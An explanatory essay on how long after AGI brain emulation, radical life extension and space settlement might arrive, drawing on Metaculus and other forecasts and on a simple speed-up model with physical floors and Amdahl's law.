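# How long after advanced AI would brain emulation, radical life extension and space settlement arrive, and what the interval means for humans and AI living together

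## The technologies, the possible orders of arrival and the period between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Scientists and engineers are also working on three other technologies that would change what a human being is or where humans live. Brain emulation would reproduce the workings of a whole brain on a computer. Radical life extension would add decades of healthy life by slowing or reversing ageing. Space settlement would create a lasting presence beyond Earth that can sustain itself and grow. If these technologies arrive after AGI, the length of the delay determines how long humans as they are now will live alongside machines that think at least as well as they do.

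The *gap* for a technology is the calendar time from AGI to that technology's first working instance. If AGI arrived in 2035 and a laboratory ran the first human brain emulation in 2050, the gap for emulation would be fifteen years. If the laboratory had done so in 2030, the gap would be minus five. The *coexistence period* is the time when AGI exists but humans are still biological, of ordinary lifespan and confined to Earth. It ends in stages. If the gap were ten years for life extension and sixty for settlement, people would spend fifty years long-lived but still confined to Earth. This assumes that humans survive the arrival of AGI. Most of the questions in Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series on a public forecasting platform, rest on the same assumption.

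### What would count as arrival

The length of the gap depends on the dates of two events, and those dates depend heavily on the test used for each. The platform's best-known AGI question concerns the "first general AI system", and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of it on a play-money prediction market, lists the full criteria. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human. The conversation includes text, images and audio, and the judges are told to be difficult. Given robot hands and written instructions, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car. It must score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a broad set of exam questions. It must also solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

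The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a quite different test. It defines AGI as a product on the market that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition leaves out robotics, but its breadth and price ceiling still make it very demanding. A system could excel in every exam on the first list and still fall short of a good solicitor over a working year.

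Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field, and the tests for it are vaguer. Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global risks, define it as a system "much better than the best human at every cognitive task", which led one of their readers to ask for something more concrete. Superintelligence needs a separate date from AGI because it could arrive much later. On 26 October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the time from a weak form of AGI to the first superintelligence was 28 months, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 8 months to almost ten years. The wait for a later technology such as brain emulation may therefore be years shorter when counted from superintelligence than when counted from AGI.

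It is hard to say how close a copy of a brain must be to count as an emulation. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them by implementing the same internal causes. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. Their "minimal brain emulation" needs a complete and verified wiring diagram, diverse cell types, connections that grow and die back, interacting systems of chemical signalling, and time steps of microseconds or less. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons.

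That checklist covers the inside of the model. "Social role-fit emulation" is a test of outward behaviour, which an emulated mind passes if it can fill an ordinary social role, such as a job. Muehlhauser (2014) adopted it in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* to set aside consciousness and personal identity. A generic emulation could pass this test without being a copy of anyone who had ever lived. An *upload* is an emulation of a particular person and keeps that person's memories and character. Manifold's *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed* accordingly requires a scan that captures at least 90% of the synapses, neurons and glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), and a running program that preserves memory and personality.

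Forecasting questions on radical life extension set different thresholds for added years. Manifold's *Will a human-proven cure for aging that increases life expectancy* requires 20 extra years of life expectancy, peer-reviewed human trials and recognition by a major medical authority. Metaculus' *Will any medical interventions for healthy adults extend average lifespans* (2020) sets the threshold at 25 years, and in October 2025 forecasters gave a 58% chance of meeting it by 2067. A stronger milestone is longevity escape velocity, the point at which remaining life expectancy grows by at least a year for each year that passes. Metaculus' *When will a country reach longevity escape velocity* (2021) measures it by a sustained rise in one country's life expectancy, and the median forecast in October 2025 was May 2054.

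In principle, space settlement has arrived when a settlement can keep itself running and growing for, say, ten years without cargo from Earth. The International Space Station has had people aboard since 2000 but would fail within months without resupply. Robotic settlement, in which machines mine, build and replace themselves, needs a separate date from human settlement because machines don't need air, farms or schools.

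### First demonstration and wide availability

Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and no one else had done so fifty years later. A technology can work and remain out of nearly everyone's reach for decades, so each of the tests above is a test of either demonstration or availability. The model-car test for AGI requires only one demonstration, while the Forecasting Research Institute's test requires a product on sale. In life extension, a successful trial is a demonstration. Manifold's *When will at least 5% of the world population be undergoing treatments* tests availability, since it requires more than 400 million people to be receiving treatment that doctors expect to add at least ten years to their lives.

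The gap between first use and widespread use may be greatest for emulation. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) and its companion questions put the first full emulation of a human brain at November 2073. Their median forecast for the most people uploaded in any five-year period, if emulation happens by 2100, was about 75,000, or fewer than one in 100,000 of the people now alive. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 302 people to 15.7 million, so they were very uncertain, but even the upper figure is a small minority of humanity.

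The delay depends on which part of the technology arrives last. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, ran 100,000 random scenarios in which emulation becomes possible once computing power, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. For each, he calculated the "overshoot", the number of emulations that a million dollars could run on the day of arrival. He thinks an emulation starts to compete with a human worker at roughly that price. When computing power comes last, the overshoot is between a thousandth of an emulation and one, so the first emulation is a prestige project and everyone else waits for cheaper machines. When neuroscience or scanning comes last, computers are already cheap, and a million dollars typically runs up to a thousand emulations, though in the most extreme scenarios it runs billions.

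Sandberg notes that if scanning is the bottleneck, a few brains may serve as templates for a large number of copies, so emulations could be common while almost nobody has been able to become one. He admits that the model's inputs are largely his own guesses, which casts more doubt on its numbers than on this mechanism.

The gap ends with the first working instance, so for an ordinary person the coexistence period lasts longer than the gap, and perhaps for their whole life.

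### What each technology would change between humans and AI

An operator can copy an AI system like a file and run it faster on faster hardware. Humans have neither option while they remain biological. Chalmers (2014) concludes in *Mind Uploading* that humans who want to match the speed and capacity of non-biological systems will probably have to give up their biological core, either by replacing parts of the brain over time or by scanning it and loading the result into a computer. Copying an emulated person or running them faster would then be limited by cost rather than biology.

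Brain emulation could be expensive at first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo written with an AI model that produced most of the appendices, estimates that running one emulation in real time would take around 20,000 top-end AI chips of the H100 class, at about $40,000 an hour. It puts the top speed at about five times that of a living person, because all the chips have to synchronise for every tenth of a millisecond of simulated brain activity. These are rough estimates that nobody has reviewed. If they are roughly right, the first uploads would still be far slower and more expensive than the AI systems around them, and the speed gap would remain long after it began to narrow.

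Life extension would narrow a different gap between humans and AI, the one in lifespan. An AI system has no natural lifespan, because its operators can store it and restart it a century later, while a human lives about eighty years. A person with 150 healthy years could hold property, keep promises or stay in office for periods that only institutions manage today, but would still think at ordinary human speed and exist in only one copy.

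Space settlement would end confinement to one planet, where a single catastrophe can reach everybody. It matters a good deal whether robots or people settle first, because if robots do, AI gains a second home while humans still have only one, and the difference between them grows.

### The possible orders

Most forecasters expect AI to come first. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus members put the chance of mind uploading before AGI at 0.5%. A year earlier, they gave a 92% chance that superintelligence would precede longevity escape velocity, if either occurs by 2300. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away". The institute, which does neuroscience research, had a researcher on the 2025 report.

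If AI arrives first, the other three technologies can follow in six different orders. When life extension arrives in that order matters most to people now alive. If it comes second, many of those who see AGI arrive may live to see emulation and settlement too. If it comes last, most of them will spend the rest of their lives in the coexistence period.

The economist Robin Hanson is a well-known advocate of the reverse order, with emulation first. An emulated person who can do any office job, and whom an employer can copy at will, would come close to passing several tests for AGI, and the gap would then be zero by definition. Keeping the two events separate requires reserving "AGI" for systems that people designed or trained rather than copied from a brain. In October 2025, 434 Metaculus members gave a 1% chance that emulation will be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. If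 it were, the first minds on computers would be human, and there would be no coexistence period in the full sense, because some humans would already be living on computers when designed AI caught up.

AGI and the other technologies could arrive almost together by coincidence, but a more likely reason is that AGI might do the remaining research on the others very fast. The forum memo on emulation gives an estimate of six months at the most optimistic, and more realistically over a year, assuming that advanced AI removes every obstacle except the physical ones. Few parliaments could prepare, debate and pass a law on the status of uploads in that time, so politically a gap of a year would differ little from simultaneous arrival.

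### Calendar time and subjective time

A digital mind could experience more than a year in one calendar year. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that a digital mind's subjective time is proportional to the speed of its computation. On this view, a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human one lives a thousand years in one calendar year, or almost three years in a day. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a more extreme case from Bostrom, in which a mind sped up a million-fold does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

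For a mind running a thousand times faster than a human's, a gap of twelve calendar years would feel like twelve thousand years, longer than the history of farming. Very little of that extra time would help with laboratory work. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature, and three months would be 250 subjective years for such a mind. The maturation time is a *physical floor*, the least time a step can take however much intelligence is applied.

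Bostrom and Shulman argue that if wars, revolutions and expropriations remain as frequent as they have been historically, but on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in an ordinary lifetime. A society that suffers one such upheaval every fifty years would, at a thousand times the pace, suffer one every eighteen days, or some 1,600 in a life of eighty years. No known society of minds runs at that pace, and politics that depends on slow humans and slow factories may never do so. Still, a coexistence period of moderate calendar length could contain far more history than its length suggests, and people who lived longer would face more of these upheavals.

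### When the clock might start

Every gap begins with AGI, and estimates of its date lie decades apart.

| Forecast | Date of forecast | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 (middle half) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, if AGI comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 (middle half) |
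| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, same condition | April–May 2026 | 2047 | – |
| Sentinel, superintelligence, if no slowdown or catastrophe | first half of 2026 | 2039 | 2028 to 2050 |

The first two rows are twenty years apart partly because their definitions differ, since a single demonstration should come before a cheap product that beats nearly all professionals. The gap would be wider if the second row's date didn't assume that most of the institute's expert panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts give that only an 80% chance. Including the other 20% moves the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not from 2050 to about 2057, if we interpolate linearly between their quartiles.

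The dates are also unstable. At the end of October 2025, the question behind the first row had a median of June 2033, according to the page of a related Metaculus question by Anthony (2020), so the median moved more than two and a half years earlier in twelve months. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Each such revision would change the gap between AGI and human brain emulation by the same amount if the emulation date stayed fixed, but that date would probably move too, because an earlier AGI would also start work on emulation earlier.

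## How to calculate an interval between two uncertain technologies

Subtracting one technology's median forecast date from another's can give a bad estimate of the gap between them, even when each median is a fair summary of what forecasters believe. A median is the date they think is as likely to be too early as too late. At the end of October 2025, Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) had a median of November 2073, and the platform's median for AGI was June 2033, a difference of a little over forty years. For life extension, the difference between the medians contradicts the answer that forecasters on the same platform give when asked about the interval itself.

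### Why subtracting medians misleads

The median interval between two technologies can differ from the gap between their median dates, because it depends on which dates go together. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2035 or 2060, and some other technology in 2040, 2070 or 2200. The medians are 2035 and 2070, which are 35 years apart. If earlier AGI dates always go with earlier dates for the other technology, the possible gaps are 10, 35 and 140 years, and the median gap is also 35. But if AGI in 2030 goes with 2200, AGI in 2035 with 2040, and AGI in 2060 with 2070, the gaps are 170, 5 and 10 years. The median gap is then 10 years, even though the median dates are the same.

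The dates are probably positively correlated. A world war or a long depression would delay both technologies, and cheaper computing would bring both forward. AGI's own research on the other technology would strengthen the correlation. Treating the dates as independent therefore tends to overstate the chance of extreme gaps, including large negative ones.

The forecasts are also heavily skewed. The middle half of the emulation forecasts on Metaculus ran from January 2042, about 32 years before the median, to 2207, more than 130 years after it. Adding or subtracting the medians of skewed quantities generally doesn't give the median of their sum or difference. For example, if two waits happen one after the other, and each has a constant chance of ending in any given year and a 50% chance of ending within ten years, the median total wait is about 24 years, not 20, because a very long wait adds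 more time than a short one can save.

The average interval equals the difference between the two average arrival dates, however the dates are correlated, but averages are of little use here. In December 2024, the median Metaculus forecast for longevity escape velocity was May 2060, with 17.4% of the probability after 2499. Moving that much probability from 2060 to 2500 makes the average more than 75 years later. Some of the forecasters presumably think escape velocity will never happen, in which case there is no average date.

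Adding medians can put events in an absurd order, such as superintelligence before the first general AI system. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus had a median of September 2027 for a weak form of AGI. Adding the median wait of 28 months from weak AGI to superintelligence gives January 2030, ten months before Metaculus' median for the first general AI system. This is probably partly because the wait is very skewed. In July 2025, when Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) had a median of about 30 months, forecasters gave a 12% chance that the wait would exceed fifty years. Different people also answered the questions, about 360 for the wait and 1,900 for the general system.

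### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast avoids the subtraction because it gives the probability of one event if another has happened. For example, *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (2024), a question by the Metaculus user will_aldred, stood at 1% in November 2025. Forecasters have to imagine a world that already has AGI and judge how quickly uploading would follow. Their answer should already account for the correlation between the dates and any help that AGI gives to neuroscience.

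Such a forecast covers only one window, however, so a 1% chance within five years is compatible with a median gap of fifteen years or of 150. The forecast also averages over every date when AGI might arrive. Someone could consistently give uploading a negligible chance if AGI comes in 2028 and a good chance if it comes in 2070, after forty more years of neuroscience. A high probability of uploading given AGI therefore doesn't have to mean that AGI would be the cause.

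The two methods' results differ most for life extension. On 31 October 2025, the Metaculus median for longevity escape velocity was May 2054. Subtracting the AGI median of June 2033 gives an interval of almost 21 years. At about the same time, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension* (2024) was at 65%, which implies a median interval of less than five years.

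Most of this conflict comes from the subtraction. The page for the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) listed June 2045 as the upper quartile for general AI, so forecasters gave a 75% chance of AGI by then. If the 65% holds whatever the date of AGI, the chance that AGI arrives by June 2045 and life extension follows within five years is 0.75 × 0.65, or 49%. Someone who believed both figures could therefore put the median date for life extension as late as 2050 and still expect it to follow AGI within five years. Life extension can arrive late because AGI is late or because the treatments are slow to follow, but only slow treatments lengthen the gap.

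That leaves a gap of about four years, between 2050 and 2054. It could be somewhat larger, since some treatments that missed the five-year window would still arrive before 2050. Differing definitions can easily explain a gap of this size. The escape-velocity question depends on a whole country's life expectancy, while the conditional question requires only that a treatment be widely available. A treatment raises life expectancy only once people have taken it and fewer of them die. A drug that slowed ageing in forty-year-olds might barely change death rates for decades, because few people die in their forties.

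Metaculus forecasters gave a 58% chance of 25 extra years of life by 2067. This forecast is a useful check because it concerns treatments, not national statistics. It is only nine points higher than the 49% for 2050, even though it allows seventeen more years, perhaps because the forecasters regard 25 years as a harder target than "radical life extension".

The remaining difference may also be noise. On 13 September 2025, the escape-velocity median on Metaculus was September 2050 and the conditional forecast was 60%. Over the next seven weeks, the median moved more than three and a half years further into the future, suggesting a longer wait, while the conditional forecast rose to 65%, suggesting a shorter one. Fewer than 150 people had answered each question.

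### The gap as a sum of steps

Neither kind of forecast comes with its working, so nobody can tell how much acceleration the forecasters assumed. A simple model makes the assumptions visible. Divide the work that remains when AGI arrives into steps, and give each step three numbers:

- *w* is the number of years the step would take at today's pace.
- *m* is its speed-up factor, or how many times faster it goes with advanced AI.
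- *f* is its physical floor, the least time it can take, in years.

The time *t* that the step takes is the larger of two quantities:

*t* = max(*w*/*m*, *f*)

The gap *G* is the sum over all the steps that must follow one another:

*G* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ

Steps that can run side by side take only as long as the longest of them. Suppose a cell experiment would take two years at today's pace, and its cells need three months to mature. A speed-up factor of four cuts the experiment to six months, and a factor of eight cuts it to three. A factor of 800 would still leave it at three months, because the cells need that long to mature. In general, raising *m* stops helping once it reaches *w*/*f*.

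*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that, after AGI, it would take 3 to 12 months to work out the rules by which neurons behave and change, 2 to 4 months to test an emulation of a mouse, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain. The order is hard to change because the scan destroys the brain, and nobody would want to attempt it before the mouse emulation works. Together, the steps would take seven to twenty months. But the seven-month total requires every step to achieve its best case. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of doing so, the chance of all three doing so would be one in a thousand.

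A sum of this kind also needs a complete list of steps, because a missing step counts as zero. Alstott (2014) argues in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that most forecasts of brain emulation consider only a fraction of the technologies it depends on, and that the slowest one may be among those left out. He thinks a detailed map of these technologies could reveal such bottlenecks even if the forecast for each one is noisy. If the list is incomplete but the other inputs are right, the formula gives a lower bound on the gap.

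### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have known for decades what happens when only part of a job gets faster. As Semiconductor Engineering's *Amdahl Limits On AI* recounts, Gene Amdahl published a paper in 1967 on how much a computing task gains from extra hardware, and the part of the task that cannot benefit always sets the limit. If a share *p* of the work goes *m* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the overall speed-up *S* is:

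*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*m*)

*S* cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however large *m* becomes. In *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, the software blogger evnm gives the example of a cook who chops vegetables for 15 minutes and roasts them for 45. Buying the vegetables ready-cut makes preparation fifteen times faster, reducing it to one minute, but the meal is ready only 23% sooner.

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to commercial aviation. AI can improve wing designs and run simulations, but a manufacturer still has to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, satisfy regulators and set up production lines. He supposes that AI could address perhaps 30% of the bottleneck, so even perfect AI would make the whole process only about 1.4 times faster. The 30% is a guess, but even at 50% the process would be at most twice as fast. To make a whole field go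 ten times faster, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly or speed up an even larger share.

In the gap formula, the steps that AI cannot speed up limit how short the gap can be. If 17 years of work remain and AI makes 90% of it ten times faster, the total falls to 3.2 years, of which 1.7 years are the 10% that AI did not speed up. If AI makes the 90% a hundred times faster instead, the total is still almost 1.9 years.

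The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the slow part will always take the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many engineers there are, they need several rounds of designing, building and testing, which take time with today's tools. With better tools and robots, though, they might rebuild the factory much more quickly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes a similar point about training AI systems, which can take months. Better algorithms have made training more efficient and could go on shortening it.

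Better tools may not make neurons mature faster, but they might reduce the number of times researchers have to wait for them to mature. The emulation memo assumes that researchers would need three or four batches of neurons if they relied on physical experiments, but only two if simulations replaced most of those experiments. Each batch would still take the same minimum time, but the total wait would fall from 6–12 months to 3–6 months.

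Trammell's argument is also a reason to keep *m* modest. A million AI researchers don't make a project a million times faster, because there may not be a million useful things to do at once.

### A worked example

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons puts the first human brain emulation in the late 2040s, on assumptions he calls optimistic. If emulation would arrive in 2048 without AGI, and AGI arrives in late 2030 (the Metaculus median as of October 2026), about 17 years of work remain when AGI arrives. The table shows the number of years between AGI and emulation for different speed-up factors. The last column splits the work into sixteen years that AI can speed up and one that it can't.

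| Speed-up factor *m* | No floor | One-year floor on the whole job | One year of work that AI cannot speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a tenfold speedup for biology. At that rate, brain emulation would arrive in the second half of 2032, while a threefold speedup would bring it in the middle of 2036.

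A one-year minimum for the whole project makes no difference to the gap until the speed-up factor passes 17. If that minimum applies to a separate step instead, it adds almost a year to the gap even at a factor of ten. Treating a long project as a single step therefore underestimates the gap, because it overlooks the minimum time each step may need.

These figures probably count some of the acceleration twice. Schons already assumes that software will soon take over most of the checking of brain wiring maps, so the 2048 date includes some help from AI. He also doubts that the gains from AI would multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, which is a reason to take the lower factors seriously.

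The example also gives the correlation between the two dates a definite form. Write *A* for the date of AGI, *B*₀ for the date at which emulation would come without it, and *B* for the date at which it does come. Ignoring floors, and as long as AGI comes first:

*B* = *A* + (*B*₀ − *A*)/*m*

With a speed-up *m* of 10, each year of delay to AGI delays emulation by 0.9 years, while with an *m* of 1 it causes no delay. Anyone who expects a large speed-up should expect the two dates to move almost together, and should be especially wary of calculating the interval from AGI and emulation forecasts that different people made on different assumptions.

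If AGI arrives in 2050, the median forecast of the experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed, emulation still arrives in 2048. The gap is then minus two years whatever the value of *m*, because no work remains for AGI to speed up. The institute's superforecasters had a median of 2047, and that three-year difference is enough to reverse the order, since AGI would then come first by at most a year. If AI systems short of AGI sped up neuroscience in the 2030s and 2040s, emulation would arrive earlier and the gap would be more negative.

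### Which input moves the answer most

As long as AGI comes well before the other technology, the speed-up factor matters most. The gap is roughly *w*/*m*, so doubling the work has the same effect as halving the speed-up, but people disagree far more about the speed-up. Raising the factor from one to ten shortens the gap in the example from 17 years to 1.7. Moving AGI across the middle half of the Metaculus forecasts, from March 2028 to October 2036, shortens it only from 6.6 years to 3.7 at a factor of three. Schons allows that human emulation might take 20 to 50 years longer than he expects. At a factor of three, that would lengthen the gap from under 6 years to between 12 and 22, which is a smaller proportional change than the tenfold reduction above.

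Most of the effect comes at the low end of the range. Raising the factor from one to two saves eight and a half years, while raising it from ten to twenty saves less than one. Whether AI can double or triple the pace of laboratory work therefore matters much more than whether it could eventually multiply that pace by a hundred.

Uncertainty about the factor also lengthens the expected gap. If factors of one, three and ten are equally likely, the average of the three gaps is about eight years. Putting the average factor of 4.7 into the formula gives only 3.6 years, because averaging the factors first gives too little weight to the long gap that results if AI barely helps.

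A better method is to calculate the gap many times with randomly drawn inputs, much as Sandberg did for the date of emulation. He let the inputs depend on one another and found a significant chance that emulation would arrive before 2064, if it is feasible. Adding an AGI date and a speed-up factor to each of his scenarios would give a full distribution of gaps that preserves the skew and the correlation. It would also include negative gaps, where emulation arrives before AGI, in proportion to their probability.

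## What prediction platforms, surveys and scenarios say

The most direct forecasts of the gap come from Metaculus, where a few dozen people have estimated the chance that each technology will exist five years after AGI. The most recent figures are 65% for widely available life extension (November 2025) and 4.5% for mind uploading (October 2026). AI researchers have answered survey questions about an earlier step, how long after human-level AI technology in general would accelerate. Scenario writers give dates for nearly everything but usually no probabilities.

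### The "Five Years After AGI" series

Metaculus launched the series on 22 July 2024 as an experiment, a week of forecasting on one topic. By early 2025 it had 33 questions. In *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, the organiser said the series was prompted by the leaders of AI companies, who talk readily about scientific advances after AGI but seem deliberately vague about who would hold power. The organiser was happy to defer to Metaculus on short-term geopolitics, but for certain long-term questions advised readers to look into the forecasters' reasoning before giving their numbers much weight, and to help with this by writing comments. Few forecasters did. In November 2025, the life-extension question had 88 forecasters and four comments.

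The series assumes that humans survive AGI, which has little effect on its forecasts if extinction is very unlikely. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) had a median forecast of 2% in October 2025 and 1% a year later. But the organiser put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 60%. Anyone who agreed, and who expected the catastrophe to kill everyone within five years of AGI, would have to cut the 4.5% chance of uploading to 1.8%.

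The assumption that humans survive could also bias the forecasts towards slow progress. If humans are more likely to survive when AI develops gradually, forecasters who assume survival would predict slower progress than they actually expect.

The table gives median Metaculus forecasts for the three technologies. For dates and durations, the range covering the middle half of the forecasts follows in brackets.

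| Event | Median forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading within five years of AGI | 1% | 76 | 16 November 2025 |
| Mind uploading within five years of AGI | 4.5% | 85 | 26 October 2026 |
| Widely available radical life extension five years after AGI | 35% | 49 | January 2025 |
| Widely available radical life extension five years after AGI | 65% | 88 | 7 November 2025 |
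| Dyson swarm under construction five years after AGI | 0.3% | 46 | November 2025 |
| New spacecraft farther out than Voyager 1 five years after AGI | 0.8% | 40 | November 2025 |
| Mind uploading before AGI | 0.5% | 92 | 26 October 2026 |
| Superintelligence before longevity escape velocity, if either comes by 2300 | 90% | 135 | 2025 |
| Time from weak AGI to superintelligence | 28.1 months (8.45 to 117) | 357 | 26 October 2026 |
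| First full emulation of a human brain | November 2073 (January 2042 to 2207) | 173 | October 2025 |
| First humans on Mars | January 2044 | – | October 2025 |
| Sustainable human presence beyond Earth by 2100 | 60% | 539 | October 2024 |

The uploading question closes on 1 January 2036. If AGI arrived after the start of 2031, the five-year period would not have ended by then, and Metaculus would have to extend the question or annul it. Metaculus's median forecast for AGI is November 2030, so the chance of this is almost even. The life-extension question stays open until 2086.

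Forecasters who take the closing dates seriously would therefore assume that AGI arrives by about 2031 in the uploading question, but at any time up to about 2081 in the life extension question, possibly after decades more of ordinary medical research. These different assumptions, rather than a belief that AGI would help biologists more than neuroscientists, may explain some of the gap between 4.5% and 65%.

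### Large movements among few forecasters

The forecast chance of uploading within five years of AGI rose from 1% in November 2025 to 4.5% in October 2026, while the number of forecasters rose by only nine. Small changes in a low probability can imply very large changes in the gap between AGI and uploading. If the chance of uploading were the same in every year after AGI, 1% within five years would imply a median wait of about 345 years, and 4.5% would imply about 75. Neither figure is a sensible estimate, because the yearly chance would almost certainly rise as research went on.

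It is also odd that the chance went up, because the median date for AGI moved earlier over the same twelve months, which leaves neuroscientists less time to prepare. Forecasters may have come to expect more help from AI. It is equally possible that a few active users moved the median, since Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight than old ones.

The life-extension figure moved even further. On Metaculus, the median was 35% and the mean 41.5% in January 2025, and by June the figure for the same question was 65%. By November, 39 people had joined the original 49. If all 39 answered 65% or more, the median would reach 65% with only six of the original 49 answering that high. The rise could therefore have happened without anyone changing their mind.

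Forecasters think life extension is about fourteen times as likely as uploading, and the wording of the questions makes this gap more surprising. Uploading only has to have happened, while the life-extension treatment has to be widely available, which normally happens much later. Different readings of "radical" may partly explain the gap. Someone who has ten extra years in mind could reasonably give a far higher probability than someone who has fifty in mind, and it is unclear how many forecasters read a question's detailed rules before they answer.

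Five years after AGI would be too soon to have seen a treatment add decades to anyone's life. Judging whether a treatment could do so would require indirect measures, such as tests of biological age, which estimate from blood or tissue how much a body has aged. In June 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 20% chance that, before 2032, a treatment approved by the US drug regulator would reverse biological age by at least ten years. That is much lower than 65%, but the question has a fixed deadline and doesn't assume AGI.

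Other forecasts on ageing are hard to reconcile. In June 2025, the median forecast date for lifespans to grow faster than 0.75 years per year was May 2063. Escape velocity is a stricter milestone, but its median forecast date that October was nine years earlier. The escape-velocity question requires success in only one country, which may explain some of the difference. The rest may be due to different people answering each question.

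Questions about life after uploading draw the fewest forecasters. In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, if there are digital people, what will be* (2024), forecasters estimate the number of digital people. The median was 67,400 in December 2024, with 22 forecasters, and 800,000 a month later, with 25. Three more forecasters and perhaps a few revisions had raised it about twelvefold. In November 2025 the median was 375,000, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 659 people to 377 million.

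That median is hard to reconcile with the expected price of emulation. Metaculus forecasters expected one hour of an emulated person's experience to cost $7,620 when the first emulation runs, or about $67 million for a year. At that price, running 375,000 emulations in real time would cost some $25 trillion a year, a large part of world economic output. Both numbers could be right if prices fell quickly after the first emulation, or if most digital people were AI systems that never had a biological brain. But only 41 people answered the cost question, and the middle half of their answers ranged from $138 to $381,000, so the conflict may mean nothing.

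### Which technology comes first

Forecasts of which technology will come first avoid the problem of the five-year window, because they don't depend on the length of the wait. Metaculus members are nearly unanimous that AGI will precede uploading, but they disagree more about whether superintelligence will precede longevity escape velocity. In 2025, the 135 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *Will artificial superintelligence precede the achievement of longevity escape velocity* gave a median probability of 90% and a mean of 81.1%. The lower mean shows that some of them thought it quite possible that longevity escape velocity would come first.

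This is compatible with the 65% probability of life extension within five years of AGI. If superintelligence follows AGI within two or three years, a treatment could come after superintelligence and still fall inside the five-year window. A treatment could also add decades to life without producing longevity escape velocity.

Settling the question could take half a century. Under the rules of an early version, a therapy counted if more than half of the 70-year-olds who took it within five years of its development were still alive fifty years later. Its date was the day a person first received it. Suppose doctors first gave patients a promising drug in 2040 and superintelligence arrived in 2045. The drug would have come first, but nobody could confirm this until the 2090s. Forecasters who want credit for a correct answer have little reason to work hard on a question that may not be settled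 in their lifetimes.

### Space

Forecasters think vast projects in space are very unlikely within five years of AGI. The median forecast for will_aldred's (2024) question, *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?*, was 0.3% in November 2025. A Dyson swarm is an enormous array of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Forecasters gave a 0.8% chance that a new craft would pass Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, within five years of AGI.

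A space settlement requires neither a Dyson swarm nor a craft that passes Voyager 1. A Dyson swarm is far bigger than any first colony, and how soon a craft could pass Voyager 1 depends mostly on travel time. The probe is about 25 billion kilometres away and still receding, so a craft launched on the day AGI arrived would have to average almost 200 kilometres per second, more than ten times Voyager's speed, to overtake it within five years. Robots could already be mining and building on the Moon while the answer to both questions was still no.

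Despite these low figures, forecasters apparently expect a large industrial expansion on Earth before anything comparable happens in space. In the same month, they thought that five years after AGI, humanity would be using 422,000 terawatt-hours of energy a year, more than twice what it uses today. They gave nuclear fusion a 20% chance of supplying over a tenth of the world's energy by then.

Metaculus' main questions about people living in space are not conditional on AGI. In October 2025, the median forecast for the first human landing on Mars was January 2044. The median for *When will the first tourist land on Mars?* (Kostas, 2022) was later than January 2050, the latest date forecasters could choose. In August 2025, the median for *What will be the population living on Mars in 2050?* (2022) was about three people. Forecasters gave a one-in-three chance that nobody would be there and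 a 0.4% chance that there would be more than a million people.

Three people on Mars would be a visiting crew rather than a settlement, so someone who expects AGI in the early 2030s and a crew of three in 2050 must expect more than fifteen years between AGI and a Mars settlement. Metaculus' *Will humans have a sustainable off-world presence by 2100?* stood at 60% in October 2024. That leaves a 40% chance of no such presence by 2100, in which case the gap would be over sixty years even if AGI didn't arrive until 2040.

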